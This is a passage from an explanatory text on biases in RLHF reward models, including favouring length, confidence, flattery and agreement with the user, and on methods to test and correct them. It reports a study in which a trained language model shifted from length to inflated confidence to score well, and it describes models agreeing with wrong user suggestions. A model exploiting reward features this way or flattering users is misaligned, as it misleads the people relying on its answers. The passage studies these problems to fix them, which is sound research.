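Agreement with the user probably explains only part of the DeBERTa result. The researchers chose questions the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100% before the suggestion, and a correct suggestion lowered it to 60%. Any change to the question may have lowered accuracy, and a neutral remark from the user would have been a useful control.

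Fein and colleagues then deleted the direction for each bias from the reward models' internal features. This reduced the effects of length and uncertainty, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%, compared with 70.1% before. The length correction also worked when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

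Fully removing the directions was sometimes harmful. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, deleting the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, deleting them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because they also carried useful information.

Deleting the direction for agreement with the user could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with right ones. The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations between score and style averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and Fein and colleagues had no simple remedy for them.

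### When an edit changes more than intended

Most questions lack the clear right answer that mathematics problems have, so the researcher has to edit an answer without changing its quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but their choice differed from that of most judges on only about 15% of those pairs, so the 89.5% figure alone would overstate the bias. For vague and technical answers, their choice differed on more than half of the pairs.

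The human judgements are necessary because the edits are imperfect. In one example, a short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. A higher score for this version would not show that length itself raises the reward model's score.

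Adding a fixed phrase is a cleaner test because it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a flattering phrase to the start of rejected answers and measures how much the reward model's accuracy falls. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does not intervene on the answers. It groups existing ones by length and reports that its model's average reward hardly differs between groups, but differences in quality between the groups could hide an effect of length.

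Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for some unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. They tested the method on film reviews in which only those starting with a vowel contained typos. One such review had a reward of −7.6. The language model rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When the language model rewrote this new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of zero.

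The method is valid if the unintended changes are the same in both directions of the rewrite and affect the reward independently of the feature under study. Correcting typos meets the first condition, because the language model does it in both directions. Rewrites that change length often fail it, because lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it. Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

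Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited answers to correct reward models. They added pairs in which they had made the rejected answer worse in one of the five ways, then continued training. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected.

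### Corrections that fail once training resumes

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, but training pushes a language model toward new answers that score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can pass a test on fixed answers and still fail when a language model is trained with it. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, using three penalty strengths with four random seeds each.

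With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only on those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. Some of the rise in confidence may come directly from shortening the answers, because expressions of doubt take up words.

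They also re-examined a published correction that subtracts the general trend of reward with length. Across all answers to a set of general questions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But some questions need longer answers than others, and a system that picks the best answer compares only answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models penalised length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had been biased before.

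A theorem in the same paper explains why better fixed datasets would not solve the problem. It describes four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting language models. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with side effects in another, shifts the bias in another and overcorrects in the last. Any score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer.

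The remedy is to train briefly against the corrected reward model, or use it to select the best of many answers, and then measure the results for true quality and the other suspected features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with two or more starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports all the evidence they consider necessary. The test still covers only the features that someone chose to measure.

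### Diagnosing a failed test

Repeating training with different random seeds helps to locate the cause of a failure. If x3 is an exact copy of x2, the final weights from gradient descent depend on the starting weights. With random starting weights of standard deviation 0.5, the final weight on the gauge averages 0.5 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The predictions of these models differ only when someone changes the gauge. If models trained with different seeds already give different predictions on the training data, the optimization or the sample size is a more likely cause.

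Random seeds can also make one method look better than another by chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks.

When an invariance method fails, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how diverse the environments are, for example with the correlation ranges described earlier, before attributing the failure to the algorithm. If results on the same data keep improving with more computation, the search is probably what limits them.

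| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The selected set is empty | no environment disturbed the causes, some inputs can replace others, or an assumption is wrong | which subsets passed the invariance test |
| Good training results, poor transfer | the system uses a spurious input, or the causes take values it never saw in training | change the suspected input with the causes fixed |
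| Results vary by random seed | the data do not separate two inputs, there are too few samples, or training is unstable | whether the seeds also disagree on the training data |
| An invariance method does no better than ordinary training | the environments are too similar, the sample is too small, or the search stops too early | correlation ranges, then more samples, then more computation |
| A probe finds the spurious input, but changing it has no effect | the information is present but unused, or the probe reads it from a cause | run the probe again with the input set at random |
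| The corrected reward model passes, but the language model gets worse | training exploits another feature, or the correction removed useful information | true quality and other features in the new answers |
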